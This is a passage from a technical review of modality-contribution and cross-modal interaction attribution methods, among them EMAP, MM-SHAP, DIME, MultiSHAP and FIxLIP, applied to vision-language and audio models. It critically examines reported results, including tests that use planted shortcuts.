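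The third classifier needs both modalities, but the right amount of interaction is not obvious. The classifier could recognize the digit and read the number separately, then multiply the two probabilities. The logarithm of that product would be additive, but the log odds that CMA uses would not. If each probability is 0.99 with the original input and 0.01 with the edited one, the interaction share is about 30%. Knowing that a classifier needs both modalities therefore doesn't establish the correct interaction share, and these experiments mainly test whether a method identifies the dominant modality.

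### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Hasić and colleagues deliberately added three. In the digit images, a small corner marker indicated the digit 0 in 2% of examples. In the text records, a line beginning "Site:" indicated the class in another 2%. In OpenI, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports, they added a hospital marker to 6% of the 2,182 studies to indicate an abnormal result.

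The classifiers then received examples in which the shortcut contradicted the other evidence. They followed the shortcut in 83%, 77% and 97% of cases respectively, and the evaluation used only those cases. On OpenI, the image accounted for an average of 18.8% of the CMA profile without a shortcut and 77.7% with the hospital marker.

CMA ranked examples by how unusual their profiles were. Its AUROC, the probability that a random shortcut case ranks as more unusual than a random ordinary case, was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for OpenI. InterSHAP reached 0.985 and 1.000 with the same ranking procedure, so the generated edits barely improved detection. When CMA flagged the most unusual 10% of profiles, it caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

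These samples were small, with at most 15 examples per group for the digits and ten for OpenI. The shortcuts were also rare, which suits a method that flags unusual profiles. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut could look typical and a legitimate example could look unusual. On OpenI, they also planted the shortcut in the modality the classifier normally uses less. A misleading phrase in the reports, which already dominate its predictions, might have changed the profile far less.

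CMA has a clearer advantage in locating the shortcut. Hasić and colleagues measured the overlap between the edited region and the planted marker as a fraction of their combined area. CMA scored 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on OpenI, while the best competing methods scored 0.56 and 0.15. CMA and one other method located the text shortcut perfectly. InterSHAP treats each modality as a whole, so it cannot locate anything within one. In one example, the classifier had misclassified a marked 7 as 0. Its prediction changed to 7 when CMA removed the marker, but did not change when only the text was edited.

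### Corrupted inputs and a commercial model

Two further tests provide weaker evidence. In the first, Hasić and colleagues gradually erased the image or masked the text, using OpenI and the classifier that predicts both digit and number. The corrupted modality's share fell towards zero. At full corruption this has to happen, as they point out, because the corrupted modality is then identical in all four coalitions and cannot change the output, so only the results at partial corruption could have been different.

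The second test applied CMA to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial multimodal model, through its API. The model answered 47 multiple-choice dermatology questions, each with a photograph and a written description. The average text share rose from 29.8% for the shortest third of descriptions to 52.7% for the longest third, while the image share fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. The interaction share was 28% to 38%.

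Hasić and colleagues write that CMA "correctly" measured this shift towards text. The direction of the shift agrees with an earlier study of how models use text in medical image questions, but the true shares for these 47 cases are unknown. The rank correlation between description length and text share was modest, at 0.36. The test does show that the method works without access to the model's weights, as long as the interface returns the probabilities of the answer options.

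## Measurements on trained image-text models

No one can determine in advance how much interaction a method should find in a model trained on real images and sentences. Most of the models measured in published work were released between 2019 and 2024. Many of the measurements involve LXMERT, a transformer from 2019. An object detector first selects 36 regions of the image. LXMERT processes the regions and the words separately, then passes both through five joint layers, where any region can affect the representation of any word. These layers allow the model to learn interactions, and its training, which included answering questions about images, encouraged it to do so.

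### EMAP on questions about images

Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to LXMERT on VQA2, the rebalanced dataset described earlier, and on GQA, another question-answering dataset whose builders tried to make both inputs necessary. The figures are accuracies averaged over 15 samples of 500 examples each.

| Dataset | LXMERT | After EMAP | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA2 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
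| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

LXMERT clearly used interactions to answer these questions, but the additive predictions still beat constant guessing by a wide margin. For example, the question term can raise the scores of all colour words when the question asks for a colour, and the image term can raise the scores of "green" and "two" for a picture of two green apples. The sum then answers "What colour are the apples?" and "How many apples are there?" correctly. It fails on a picture of a red car beside a blue bus, because the image term favours the same colour whichever vehicle the question mentions.

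The image term seems to have added little to the accuracy of LXMERT's additive predictions. Text-only networks did about as well, reaching 44.3% on the full VQA2 test set and 41.1% on GQA's.

### Seven tasks from social media

Hessel and Lee then trained several interactive models on each of seven tasks not designed to require cross-modal interaction, and applied EMAP to the best model for each task. AUC is the probability that a random member of a class scores higher than a random non-member.

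| Task | Examples | Metric | Best model | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: the author's intent | 1,300 | AUC | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: semiotic relation of text and image | 1,300 | AUC | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: contextual relation of text and image | 1,300 | AUC | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: overlap of text and image | 3,900 | F1 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: more popular of two posts | 87,200 | Accuracy | 64.2 | 64.1 |
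| Twitter: sentiment, smaller set | 600 | AUC | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, larger set | 4,000 | Accuracy | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Only the overlap task shows a noticeable loss, of 2.4 F1 points. On the other six tasks, the model and its EMAP predicted the same class for more than 95% of examples, so their similar scores don't mask many offsetting changes. The larger sentiment set also resolves the case left open earlier, where a support vector machine beat a linear model by almost five points. Removing interactions between text and image leaves nearly all of that gain intact.

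The best model was a support vector machine on four tasks and a version of LXMERT on the other three. Hessel and Lee gave this version the logits of a trained linear model so that it only had to learn what the linear model missed, which they hoped would steer it towards interactions. On Reddit popularity and the smaller sentiment set, removing its interactions still did not reduce performance.

Three of the seven tasks involve predicting how a text relates to its picture. EMAP lowers the score on only one of them, although all three seem to require cross-modal interaction by definition. On that task, EMAP most often changed predictions from "the text is represented in the image" to "the text is not represented". This change made 255 correct predictions wrong and corrected 165 wrong ones. One of the examples it got wrong concerns a dog's eyebrows, which are hard to spot in the photograph without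 having read the caption.

One of three possible explanations Hessel and Lee offer for the overall result is that the tasks may not need complex reasoning across modalities. They doubt that this is the whole story, because people may outperform additive models on these tasks, and because adding a few carefully chosen examples can often make an additive model fail even if it did well on the original data. They suggest estimating how well people would do additively, a comparison that would be useful but difficult to construct.

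Alternatively, networks may need far more data to learn interactions. The Instagram results fit this explanation, since the ordinary fine-tuned LXMERT did worse than a linear model of the text alone on all three tasks. The Reddit result fits it less well, because additive projection caused no loss there even with 87,200 examples. The remaining possibility is that the models processed each modality too poorly to learn useful interactions. If so, the findings may not hold for models with better image and text encoders than those of 2020.

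They recommend reporting five results for any new classification task: a constant or random predictor, the best model for each single modality, the best additive model, the best interactive model, and the EMAP of that interactive model. They also say reviewers shouldn't reject a new task just because current models gain nothing from interaction on it.

### Text shares of LXMERT, CLIP and ALBEF

Unlike EMAP, which measures how much cross-modal interactions contribute to accuracy, MM-SHAP measures how much of the total absolute Shapley value comes from text tokens and how much from image patches. Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP to six models on VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each image with a correct caption and a "foil", which is the same caption with one word or phrase changed. The foils test whether a model can detect, for example, a wrong number, action or spatial relation.

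The six models were LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF. CLIP encodes the image and the text separately and scores how well the two encodings match. ALBEF also starts with separate encoders but adds layers that process the two together. Its four versions share the same pretraining but were fine-tuned (trained further) on different tasks. Ranking accuracy is how often a model scores the caption above its foil. Guessing gives 50%.

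| Model | Text share | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| CLIP | 50.7% | 64.0% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned to locate described objects | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned for image retrieval on Flickr30k | 60.6% | 72.1% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned for image retrieval on MSCOCO | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned for question answering | 62.4% | 50.7% |

Fine-tuning changed ALBEF's text share by up to 6.4 points. The version trained to locate objects relied least on text, and the one trained to answer questions relied most. That ordering is plausible, since the wording of a question often suggests the likely answer. But the question-answering version could no longer do the alignment task and classified every caption and foil the same way. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that MM-SHAP still returns a value in this case, but that value is hard to interpret because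 a share doesn't show how strongly the model responds to its inputs.

Text share and correctness were almost unrelated. Within each model and foil type, their rank correlation was usually about 0.02 and rarely reached 0.12. Models tend to rank captions with small numbers higher, and in one counting test the correct captions contain large numbers and the foils small ones. LXMERT's ranking accuracy was 42.6% on that test and 69.2% when the correct captions contained the small numbers, but its text share was nearly the same (46.4% and 47.3%).

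Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that MM-SHAP captures something that accuracy doesn't. Their evidence is that the score is stable and uncorrelated with accuracy, which is weak by itself because a score dominated by noise would be too. The differences between models are better evidence. LXMERT's text share was below that of every ALBEF version on all eleven test sets, which is unlikely to result from noise. The gap could still reflect how each model reacts to blacked-out patches.

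### Which modality did LXMERT prefer?

Researchers have given conflicting answers to this question. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) replaced one modality of each example with the same modality from a random other example and measured the drop in accuracy. On VQA2, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 36.5% with a random image and to 27.4% with a random question, so replacing the question reduced accuracy more.

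*Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers had five models predict a hidden phrase in a caption, with or without the image, and the type of object in a hidden image region, with or without the caption. Removing the image worsened word prediction by up to 25%, measured by the model's loss (prediction error). Removing the caption worsened region prediction by only 1% to 10%, and LXMERT was the least affected.

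Parcalabescu and Frank agree with the second group because LXMERT has a text share of 41.9%. That figure is for image-sentence alignment, whereas Gat and colleagues studied question answering. On that task, even MM-SHAP shows LXMERT relying slightly more on text than on images. The table below puts the accuracy results on the same scale by dividing the accuracy drop from removing the text by the sum of the drops from removing the text and removing the image.

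| Task | What changes | Output | LXMERT's text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA2 questions | Inputs swapped between examples | Accuracy | 56% |
| VQA2 questions | Inputs deleted | Accuracy | 61% |
| VQA2 questions | Words and patches masked | Model score | 51.5% |
| GQA questions | Words and patches masked | Model score | 57.8% |
| Alignment, correct captions | Words and patches masked | Model score | 35.5% |
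| Alignment, random captions | Words and patches masked | Model score | 62.8% |

The second row uses Parcalabescu and Frank's own deletion test, in which accuracy was 31% without the image and 8% without the question. All four question-answering results are at least 50%. The two alignment results use the same method and the same photographs from MSCOCO, a dataset of captioned images, but fall on opposite sides of 50%, so LXMERT had no single modality preference for MM-SHAP to detect.

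Nor does the choice between Shapley values and simple removal explain the dispute. Treat each modality as one player, and compare the two removal losses:

[val(both) − val(image)] − [val(both) − val(text)] = val(text) − val(image)

The difference between the two Shapley values is also val(text) − val(image), because each modality receives half of the interaction and the halves cancel. With the same outputs and the same reference, the two methods therefore agree on which modality matters more. Any disagreement must come from a difference in the task, the output or the reference, or from the fact that MM-SHAP sums absolute token values.

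Changing only the output being measured can reverse which modality looks more important. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, and the correct answer always leads the runner-up by 1 logit. Without the text, the lead becomes −0.1 on every question. Without the image, it stays at 1 on half of the questions and becomes −4 on the rest. Removing the text therefore lowers accuracy more (by 100 points, compared with 50 for the image), but removing the image lowers the average lead more (by 2.5 logits, compared with 1.1 for the text).

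How much accuracy falls when the image or the question is removed depends on the task. Gat and colleagues found almost no preference for either input on yes-or-no questions, with losses of 20.7 points for the image and 21.5 for the question. On questions with open answers, the model relied more on the question, with losses of 44.1 points for the image and 57.4 for the question. Replacing an open question with a different one usually changes the kind of answer needed, such as from a colour to an object, and accuracy then drops to 3.5%, the same as always giving the most common answer. With the wrong image, the original question still narrows down the answers, and the model gets 16.8% right.

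Hu and colleagues also object that swapping sometimes takes the replacement from an example with the same label and sometimes from one with a different label. These two cases change the model's accuracy in opposite directions, and the Perceptual Score averages them.

Frank and colleagues measured something different. They compared how much images help in predicting words with how much words help in predicting image regions, rather than comparing the effects of text and image on one output. The two losses have different definitions, and the targets differ in quality. An automatic object detector supplied the labels for the regions, and Frank and colleagues found these much noisier than they expected. They suspect that the models ignored the captions because captions don't help to predict a detector's mistakes. They also used a version of LXMERT that they had pretrained on a different set of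 captions, so the three studies did not examine the same weights.

Their language-only control shows another limit of removal tests. Without the image, the image-text models predicted words less well than a text-only model trained on the same captions. Part of the drop in performance from removing the image therefore came from how these models handle a missing image, not from the loss of information that only the image could supply.

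Gat and colleagues also claim that more accurate models tend to perceive images less, but their own VQA2 results show the opposite. Across four models, ordered from least to most accurate, the loss from a wrong image rises from 26.4 to 28.7, 30.6 and 32.5 points. Their VQA-CP results fit the claim better. In this version of the data, the common answers differ between training and test, and the most accurate of three models, CSS, had the smallest image score.

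Their follow-up to that low score is more convincing than the trend. They suspected that CSS owed its lead to the mix of answers in its generated training examples, so they trained an older model on the original images and questions, resampled to give the same mix. This raised the older model from 52.2% to 57.5%, against 57.9% for CSS. On SocialIQ, a dataset of videos with questions about social situations, the score was low for the video and much higher for the proposed answer. A classifier given only the proposed answer then reached 68.7%, compared with 67.4% for the full model.

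### Does CLIP's 50% mean that it is balanced?

Parcalabescu and Frank expected a model to use both modalities equally for alignment. CLIP came closest, which they attribute to its late fusion. But late fusion alone doesn't produce balance, because a model that adds an image score to a text score can give either one nearly all the weight.

CLIP does not add scores. It turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers, multiplies them entry by entry and sums the products. A simplified version shows what Shapley values make of this. Suppose each word i adds a_i to a text total A, each patch j adds b_j to an image total B, and the output is A × B, with missing words and patches adding nothing. The output is then a sum of products a_i b_j, each of which requires one word and one patch. Shapley values split every product equally between the two, so

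sum over words = ½ AB

sum over patches = ½ AB

If all the a_i and b_j are positive, the text share is exactly 50%, because the whole output is interaction and the attribution rule divides it equally between text and image. The share would stay the same if every word were a hundred times more influential or if there were more patches.

The real CLIP differs from this because words affect one another inside the text encoder, a black image has its own encoding, and positive and negative effects can cancel within a modality. Its text share on the eleven VALSE test sets ranges from 44.7% to 52.6%, which could result from dividing an interaction equally between the modalities or from a real balance between their separate effects. Distinguishing these explanations requires CLIP's scores for the image alone, the text alone and neither. If those three scores are about the same, the balance mostly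 reflects the equal division of an interaction.

### Models that generate text

The models discussed so far are encoders, which read their inputs and return a score. Most later image-text models are decoders, in which a language model receives the encoded image and a prompt and writes its answer one token at a time. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, also by Parcalabescu and Frank, measured four open decoders released between October 2023 and August 2024, each with seven billion parameters. The text shares below are for 100 questions from VQA2. In one setting the model explained its answer afterwards, and in the other it reasoned in writing before answering.

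| Model | Accuracy | Text share: answer | Text share: later explanation | Text share: prior reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

The answers depended far more on text than those of any encoder above. The more accurate models had lower text shares, although four models are too few to establish a pattern. In the paper's full results, text shares on a balanced version of GQA are the same as on ordinary GQA or slightly lower. The paper's discussion reports that reliance on text increased on the balanced version, but the full results list the figures it quotes under ordinary GQA.

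Part of the gap between decoders and encoders may come from the prompt. In the multiple-choice tests, a decoder's prompt contains two captions labeled A and B and ends with the start of an answer. An encoder gets no such prompt, and its only text is the caption. Hiding words in the decoder's prompt can stop the model from producing a letter at all, and MM-SHAP counts the resulting change as a contribution from text. A text share of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the image supplies only a tenth of the evidence for choosing A over B.

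The lower text share for explanations suggests that the models used the image more when explaining than when answering, but it could also result from how the method averages contributions. The method computes each input's relative contribution to every generated token, averages these over the whole output, and only then takes absolute values. A word that raises one output token by some share and lowers the next by the same share therefore counts as zero. Explanations are much longer than answers, so they allow more of this cancellation. If cancellation affects words more than patches, the text share falls even if the models use the image no more than they do when answering. The paper rules out output length as a cause because it matches the number of patches to the number of text tokens in the input, but that matching does not affect cancellation across the output.

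The same study uses *CC-SHAP* to measure whether an answer and its explanation depend on the same inputs. The score is the cosine similarity between the contributions of all words and patches to the answer and their contributions to the explanation. It is 1 if the two sets of contributions are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For explanations given after the answer on VQA2, mPLUG-Owl3 scored 0.43, BakLLaVA 0.22, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna 0.12 and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral −0.07. On VALSE, mPLUG-Owl3 averaged 0.12 and the other three between −0.04 and −0.06.

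The negative scores, which the paper interprets as inconsistency, are so close to zero that "unrelated" is a better description. Noise in the estimated Shapley values would also pull the scores towards zero. Estimating the values for one example took about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models, which explains the small samples. A low score is not necessarily a fault, because a model may need one region of the picture to answer "Where is the horse?", while a good explanation may mention several others. CC-SHAP compares individual inputs, so it can be zero even when the answer and the explanation have identical text shares.

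### Audio models and current systems

In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) adapted MM-SHAP to two language models that accept audio. They silenced short stretches of a recording and masked words in the question, using equal numbers of stretches and words. The questions came from MuChoMusic, a multiple-choice test about pieces of music.

Qwen-Audio answered 44% of the questions correctly with an audio share of 23%. MU-LLaMA had an audio share of 50% but answered only 30% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When Morais and Fuentes removed a worked example from the prompt, both models' audio shares fell by two or three points.

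They conclude that balanced use of the modalities does not guarantee good performance. The share also depends on the task. When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe a recording instead of choosing an answer, its audio share rose to 73% (the paper prints "0.73%", evidently meaning a share of 0.73).

A model with a small audio share can still use the sound. In one example, Qwen-Audio had to name a sound effect, and the stretch where the bell rings contributed positively to the word "bell". A piano note unrelated to the answer also had a strong effect. Morais and Fuentes saw similar patterns in their other questions about single sounds, but they had only 13 of these, many selected from correct answers with extreme audio shares. MU-LLaMA's contributions were more spread out, and the negative values were as strong as the positive ones. Since MM-SHAP ignores signs, these opposing effects raise the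 audio share even where they cancel in the output.

*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) extends the approach to systems that transcribe speech from both sound and video. It excludes the prompt and special tokens, which avoids crediting a modality for formatting instructions. It assigns Shapley values to the encoded audio and video features instead of the raw input, so when one feature is hidden, its neighbours may still contain information about the same moment.

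These studies cover today's systems poorly. The newest general image-text model among them, mPLUG-Owl3, dates from August 2024, and both music models are from 2023. The test closest to a current commercial system is the one by Hasić and colleagues described earlier, which used 47 dermatology questions. EMAP and MM-SHAP need only a model's outputs, not its weights, but those outputs must include scores for specific answers. Collecting these scores takes many model runs because the methods use many examples and altered inputs.

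## Interactions between image regions and words

A single interaction score for an image and a sentence doesn't show which image regions interact with which words. Suppose an image has one patch showing a dog and one showing a cat, and the caption contains the words "dog" and "cat". One model adds 1 to its score for each word that appears together with its matching patch. Another adds 1 for "dog" with the cat patch and 1 for "cat" with the dog patch. In both models, neither modality has a main effect and the interaction is 2. Shapley values for individual tokens don't distinguish the models either, because every word and patch receives ½ in both.

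Scores for pairs of inputs would distinguish the two models, but there are many pairs. A version of CLIP that divides an image into 196 patches and reads a 30-token caption has 226 inputs and therefore 226 × 225 / 2 = 25,425 pairs. Of these, 5,880 join a patch to a word, 19,110 join two patches and 435 join two words. The interaction of each pair is an average over coalitions of the other 224 inputs.

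### DIME

DIME, a method by Lyu and colleagues, splits a model's logit into an additive part and an interaction part, as EMAP does, and explains each part with LIME. LIME is an older method that hides random pieces of an input and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. DIME alters one modality at a time and does not score pairs of image regions and words. It produces four explanations, one for the image and one for the text in each part.

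In one example, LXMERT answers "glass" to the question "What is the table made of?" The additive part highlights a bottle, a wine glass and the glass table, all of which favour the answer "glass" whatever the question. The interaction part highlights only the table.

Each altered image requires N model runs, one with each text in DIME's table. The resulting map shows which regions interact with the question as a whole, but not which word each region interacts with.

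Lyu and colleagues first tested DIME on a task with a known answer. The label was the sign of the sum of all the entries of two ten-number vectors plus the vectors' dot product. The additive explanation of the first vector should therefore match its entries, and the interaction explanation should match the products of corresponding entries. The table shows the average correlations for a network that was 97.3% accurate.

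| Explanation of the first vector | Correlation with entries | Correlation with products |
|---|---|---|
| DIME, additive part | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| DIME, interaction part | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| LIME on the whole model | 0.70 | 0.63 |

LIME without the split explains the whole model fairly well, although the paper concludes that it explains neither part accurately. Removing an entry x whose partner is z lowers the total by x + xz. The two terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so even a perfect explanation of the whole would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each.

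A test on real images measured how much the image explanations changed when the question was replaced with another about the same picture. For LXMERT, the cosine distance (0 for identical patterns, 1 for unrelated ones) was 0.001 for the additive part and 0.808 for the interaction part. The additive distance had to be close to zero because the additive image term is an average over many texts. The interaction distance would also be high if the interaction maps were mostly noise. Explaining the same question twice would show how much of that distance is noise.

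Five annotators then used the explanations to judge whether each of 52 answers came from the text, the image, their interaction or a mixture. With DIME instead of LIME, their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.18 to 0.57. The study had no ground truth for these judgements, so it shows that DIME's explanations are easier to agree on, but not that the judgements were right.

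DIME also needs a model that outputs graded scores. It often produced nothing meaningful for a model that returned only a single answer, because hiding parts of the input rarely changed that answer.

### Second derivatives

The MULTIVIZ toolkit by Liang and colleagues finds interacting pairs using mixed second derivatives. Differentiating f_T(t) + f_V(v) with respect to t removes the image term, and differentiating the result with respect to v removes the text term. An additive model's mixed second derivative is therefore zero everywhere, so a nonzero value indicates an interaction.

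The user picks a word. The toolkit differentiates the model's output with respect to each number in the word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), adds up the results, and differentiates the sum with respect to every pixel or image region. For the word "birds" in one caption, the largest values fall on the birds in the picture. The method doesn't need a table of mismatched pairs, but it does need access to the model's internals.

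Liang and colleagues call the test necessary and sufficient, but this is true only for smooth functions. The function max(0, t + v − 1) computes "and" for binary inputs, yet its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line t + v = 1, where it is undefined. Even for a smooth model, the derivative describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, so it can be near zero for a word whose removal would change the answer.

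In a user study, participants tried to predict a model's output from the toolkit's displays. For LXMERT's answers to VQA2 questions, they were right 55% of the time when they saw only the importance of each modality's parts and 65% of the time when they also saw cross-modal interactions. The gains on two other tasks were 3.7 and 5 points, less than the standard deviation between participants. Each condition had only three participants.

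In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) go beyond tiny changes by adding up second derivatives along a path from a black image and a caption of padding tokens to the actual image and caption. The total is the second difference between the two modalities, with the start of the path as the reference.

They then divide this total among pairs. CLIP is a *dual encoder*: its similarity score is a sum of products g_k h_k, where the numbers g_k encode the image and the numbers h_k encode the text. The mixed derivative of a product g_k h_k is the derivative of g_k times the derivative of h_k, so the score for image feature i and text feature j is

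A_ij = Σ_k (effect of i on g_k) × (effect of j on h_k)

Each effect is the feature's distance from its reference value times the average derivative along the path, estimated in 50 steps. Summing the scores of all features in a patch and a token gives one score per patch-token pair.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as based on integrated Hessians, which are tables of second derivatives. With a dual encoder, the calculation requires only first derivatives, or Jacobians, so it takes less computation than that name suggests. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) calls the method *integrated Jacobians* and uses the scores to predict where people look. First derivatives are not enough for a model with joint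 layers, such as LXMERT.

Moeller and colleagues usually apply the method to a late hidden layer rather than to the input patches and words. At that layer, the values at one position also contain information from other positions, so a high score for a patch doesn't strictly mean that the evidence was in that patch.

### MultiSHAP

*MultiSHAP* estimates the Shapley interaction index for each pair of image patch and text token, without using derivatives. It measures these interactions in the logit of one answer for question answering, and in CLIP's similarity score for image-text retrieval. It replaces missing patches with zeros and missing words with mask tokens.

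The method draws up to 128 random coalitions per example. For each coalition, it takes every patch-token pair with both members absent, adds the patch and token separately and together, and records the second difference. Both members are absent from about a quarter of coalitions, so each entry of the matrix averages about 32 second differences. One example takes 70 seconds on a laptop.

A positive entry means that the patch and the word reinforce each other. A negative entry can mean that they conflict or that they are redundant, as when a banana patch and the word "banana" would each be enough for the answer "banana". The sign also depends on which output the method explains. When a model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", the white dog's entries were mostly negative because that dog is evidence against "no".

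The *synergy ratio* is the sum of the positive entries divided by the sum of the absolute values of all entries. For a photograph of a baby with a banana, the ratio was 0.571 with the correct caption and 0.474 with a caption about a watermelon. But a higher ratio doesn't indicate correctness. Two correct answers to VQA2 questions had ratios of 0.565 and 0.408, and two wrong ones had 0.622 and 0.419.

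Averaged over 500 examples per dataset, the ratio was 0.515 on VQA2, 0.517 on questions about photographs of patients with genetic syndromes, 0.537 on Flickr30k and 0.558 on MSCOCO. Errors scattered evenly around zero would give 0.5. At 0.515, positive and negative entries almost cancel, leaving a net interaction of 3% of the absolute total. *MultiSHAP* interprets small differences between these averages as differences in how models reason, but they could also reflect the amount of sampling noise in each matrix.

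Across three syndromes, the ratio fell from 0.613 to 0.591 to 0.543 as the typical facial features became less distinctive. This order was expected, but three groups would fall into it by chance one time in six. The paper does not test whether the highlighted pairs predict the model's behaviour or coincide with labelled objects, so the only evidence for its individual heat maps is visual inspection.

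### FIxLIP

FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, also hides patches and words, but it estimates all the pairs at once by regression. The game is CLIP's similarity score for a partly masked image and a partly masked caption. Hidden patches become zeros, and the text encoder ignores hidden words. For a set M of visible tokens, FIxLIP approximates the score by

val(M) ≈ e_0 + sum of e_i over tokens in M + sum of e_ij over pairs in M

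The pairs include two patches and two words as well as a patch and a word. To fit this function, FIxLIP minimizes the squared error over all masks, weighting each mask by

p^|M| × (1 − p)^(n − |M|)

This is the probability of drawing the mask M if one keeps each of the n tokens independently with probability p. In practice, FIxLIP draws masks this way and fits the function to the resulting scores.

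The fitted pair terms are *weighted Banzhaf interactions*, named after John Banzhaf, who devised a related measure of voting power:

e_ij = Σ_T p^|T| (1 − p)^(n − 2 − |T|) × δ_ij(T)

This averages the same second differences δ_ij(T) as the Shapley interaction index, but weights the sets T of already visible tokens differently. The Shapley index gives every coalition size the same total weight, including nearly empty coalitions. By contrast, with p = 0.7 and 60 tokens, about 95% of masks keep between 35 and 49 tokens.

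With p = 0.5, every coalition has the same weight. The algorithm printed in *MultiSHAP* draws coalitions this way, so it estimates a Banzhaf interaction. However, the paper's text describes sampling by coalition size, which would suit the Shapley index.

Baniecki and colleagues recommend the adjustable p because a mostly hidden image is unlike anything in CLIP's training data. Raising p above 0.5 puts more weight on masks that leave most of the input visible. In their tests, explanations computed with p = 0.7 described the model better when less than half of the input was missing, and those with p = 0.3 did better when more than half was missing.

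The choice of p also changes the fitted terms. Suppose a score is 1 only if one word and two particular patches are all visible, and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.7, the best fit has a constant of 0.343, pair terms of 0.7 and single-token terms of −0.49. These add up to 0.973 for the complete input, where the true score is 1. With p = 0.5 they add up to 0.875. The single-token terms are negative, although no token ever lowers the score, because the fitted function has no three-token term and the other terms compensate for its absence.

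### Many scores from few encodings

CLIP encodes images and texts separately, so FIxLIP can reuse each encoding. It draws m_I masked images and m_T masked texts, encodes each once and then compares every image with every text. This gives m_I × m_T scores from m_I + m_T encodings, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts give a million scores from 2,000 encodings. The scores form a table like EMAP's, except that its rows and columns are masked versions of one caption and one image.

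Scores in the same row or column share an input, so a million of them are less informative than a million independent scores. Baniecki and colleagues prove a bound which implies that the estimate of the fitting error is no noisier than one from 500 independent scores. The sampling works because masking each token independently also makes the masks for the two modalities independent of each other. Nobody knows whether Shapley weights can be separated in the same way.

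On SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder, this sped up the model runs by a factor of more than 20 and the whole calculation, including the regression, by a factor of about five. The regression is still large with 25,425 pairs, so for bigger models FIxLIP either keeps only the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores, which form 2,556 pairs, or fits only the 5,880 pairs that combine a patch with a word.

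### Predicting the effect of deletions

One way to test an explanation is to delete or insert tokens in the order it ranks them and see whether the score falls quickly with deletion or rises quickly with insertion. Moeller and colleagues did this for one modality at a time on MSCOCO. The table gives the area under each deletion and insertion curve for OpenAI's CLIP.

| Test | Integrated Jacobians | Best alternative | Random order |
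|---|---|---|---|
| Delete patches (lower is better) | 16.33 | 20.25 | 20.47 |
| Insert patches (higher is better) | 24.43 | 20.60 | 20.47 |
| Delete words (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Insert words (higher is better) | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

The advantage is clear for patches, where the alternatives barely beat a random order. For words, a version of LIME adapted to pairs does about as well, and it does better on a second CLIP model.

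Baniecki and colleagues extended the test to sets of tokens. For each set size, they search for the sets that the fitted function scores highest and lowest, run the model on both, and measure the area between the two curves. On 1,000 image-caption pairs from MSCOCO, FIxLIP separated high-scoring from low-scoring sets better than integrated Jacobians and the methods that give one score per token. It also found tokens whose deletion raised the similarity. They attribute the weaker result for integrated Jacobians to the method's lack of terms for single tokens and for pairs within a modality.

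The design of the comparison also favours FIxLIP, because the test measures how well a method predicts the scores of masked inputs, and FIxLIP fits those scores directly. Integrated Jacobians divide up a single second difference and were not designed to predict the score of an arbitrary mask.

Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, applied FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. BiomedCLIP's tokenizer splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", so random masks can hide some fragments but not others. To avoid this, they used a grammatical parser to group related words and then hid or showed each group as a unit.

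On captions of fewer than ten words, grouping raised the area between the curves from 0.73 to 0.79. On captions of more than 30 words, the ungrouped tokens did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that these tokens track the model's scattered attention to background noise. But if the model responds to those words, a faithful explanation should include them. Grouping also improved the regression's fit, but the two regressions fit different sets of masked captions, and a game with fewer possible masks is easier to fit.

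### Agreement with labelled objects

The *pointing game* tests whether the patches linked to a word lie on the object that the word names. On MSCOCO, Moeller and colleagues found that the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's labelled box in 79.0% of cases for OpenAI's CLIP, compared with 54.6% for the best alternative. On Flickr30k, the figures were 72.1% and 51.4%.

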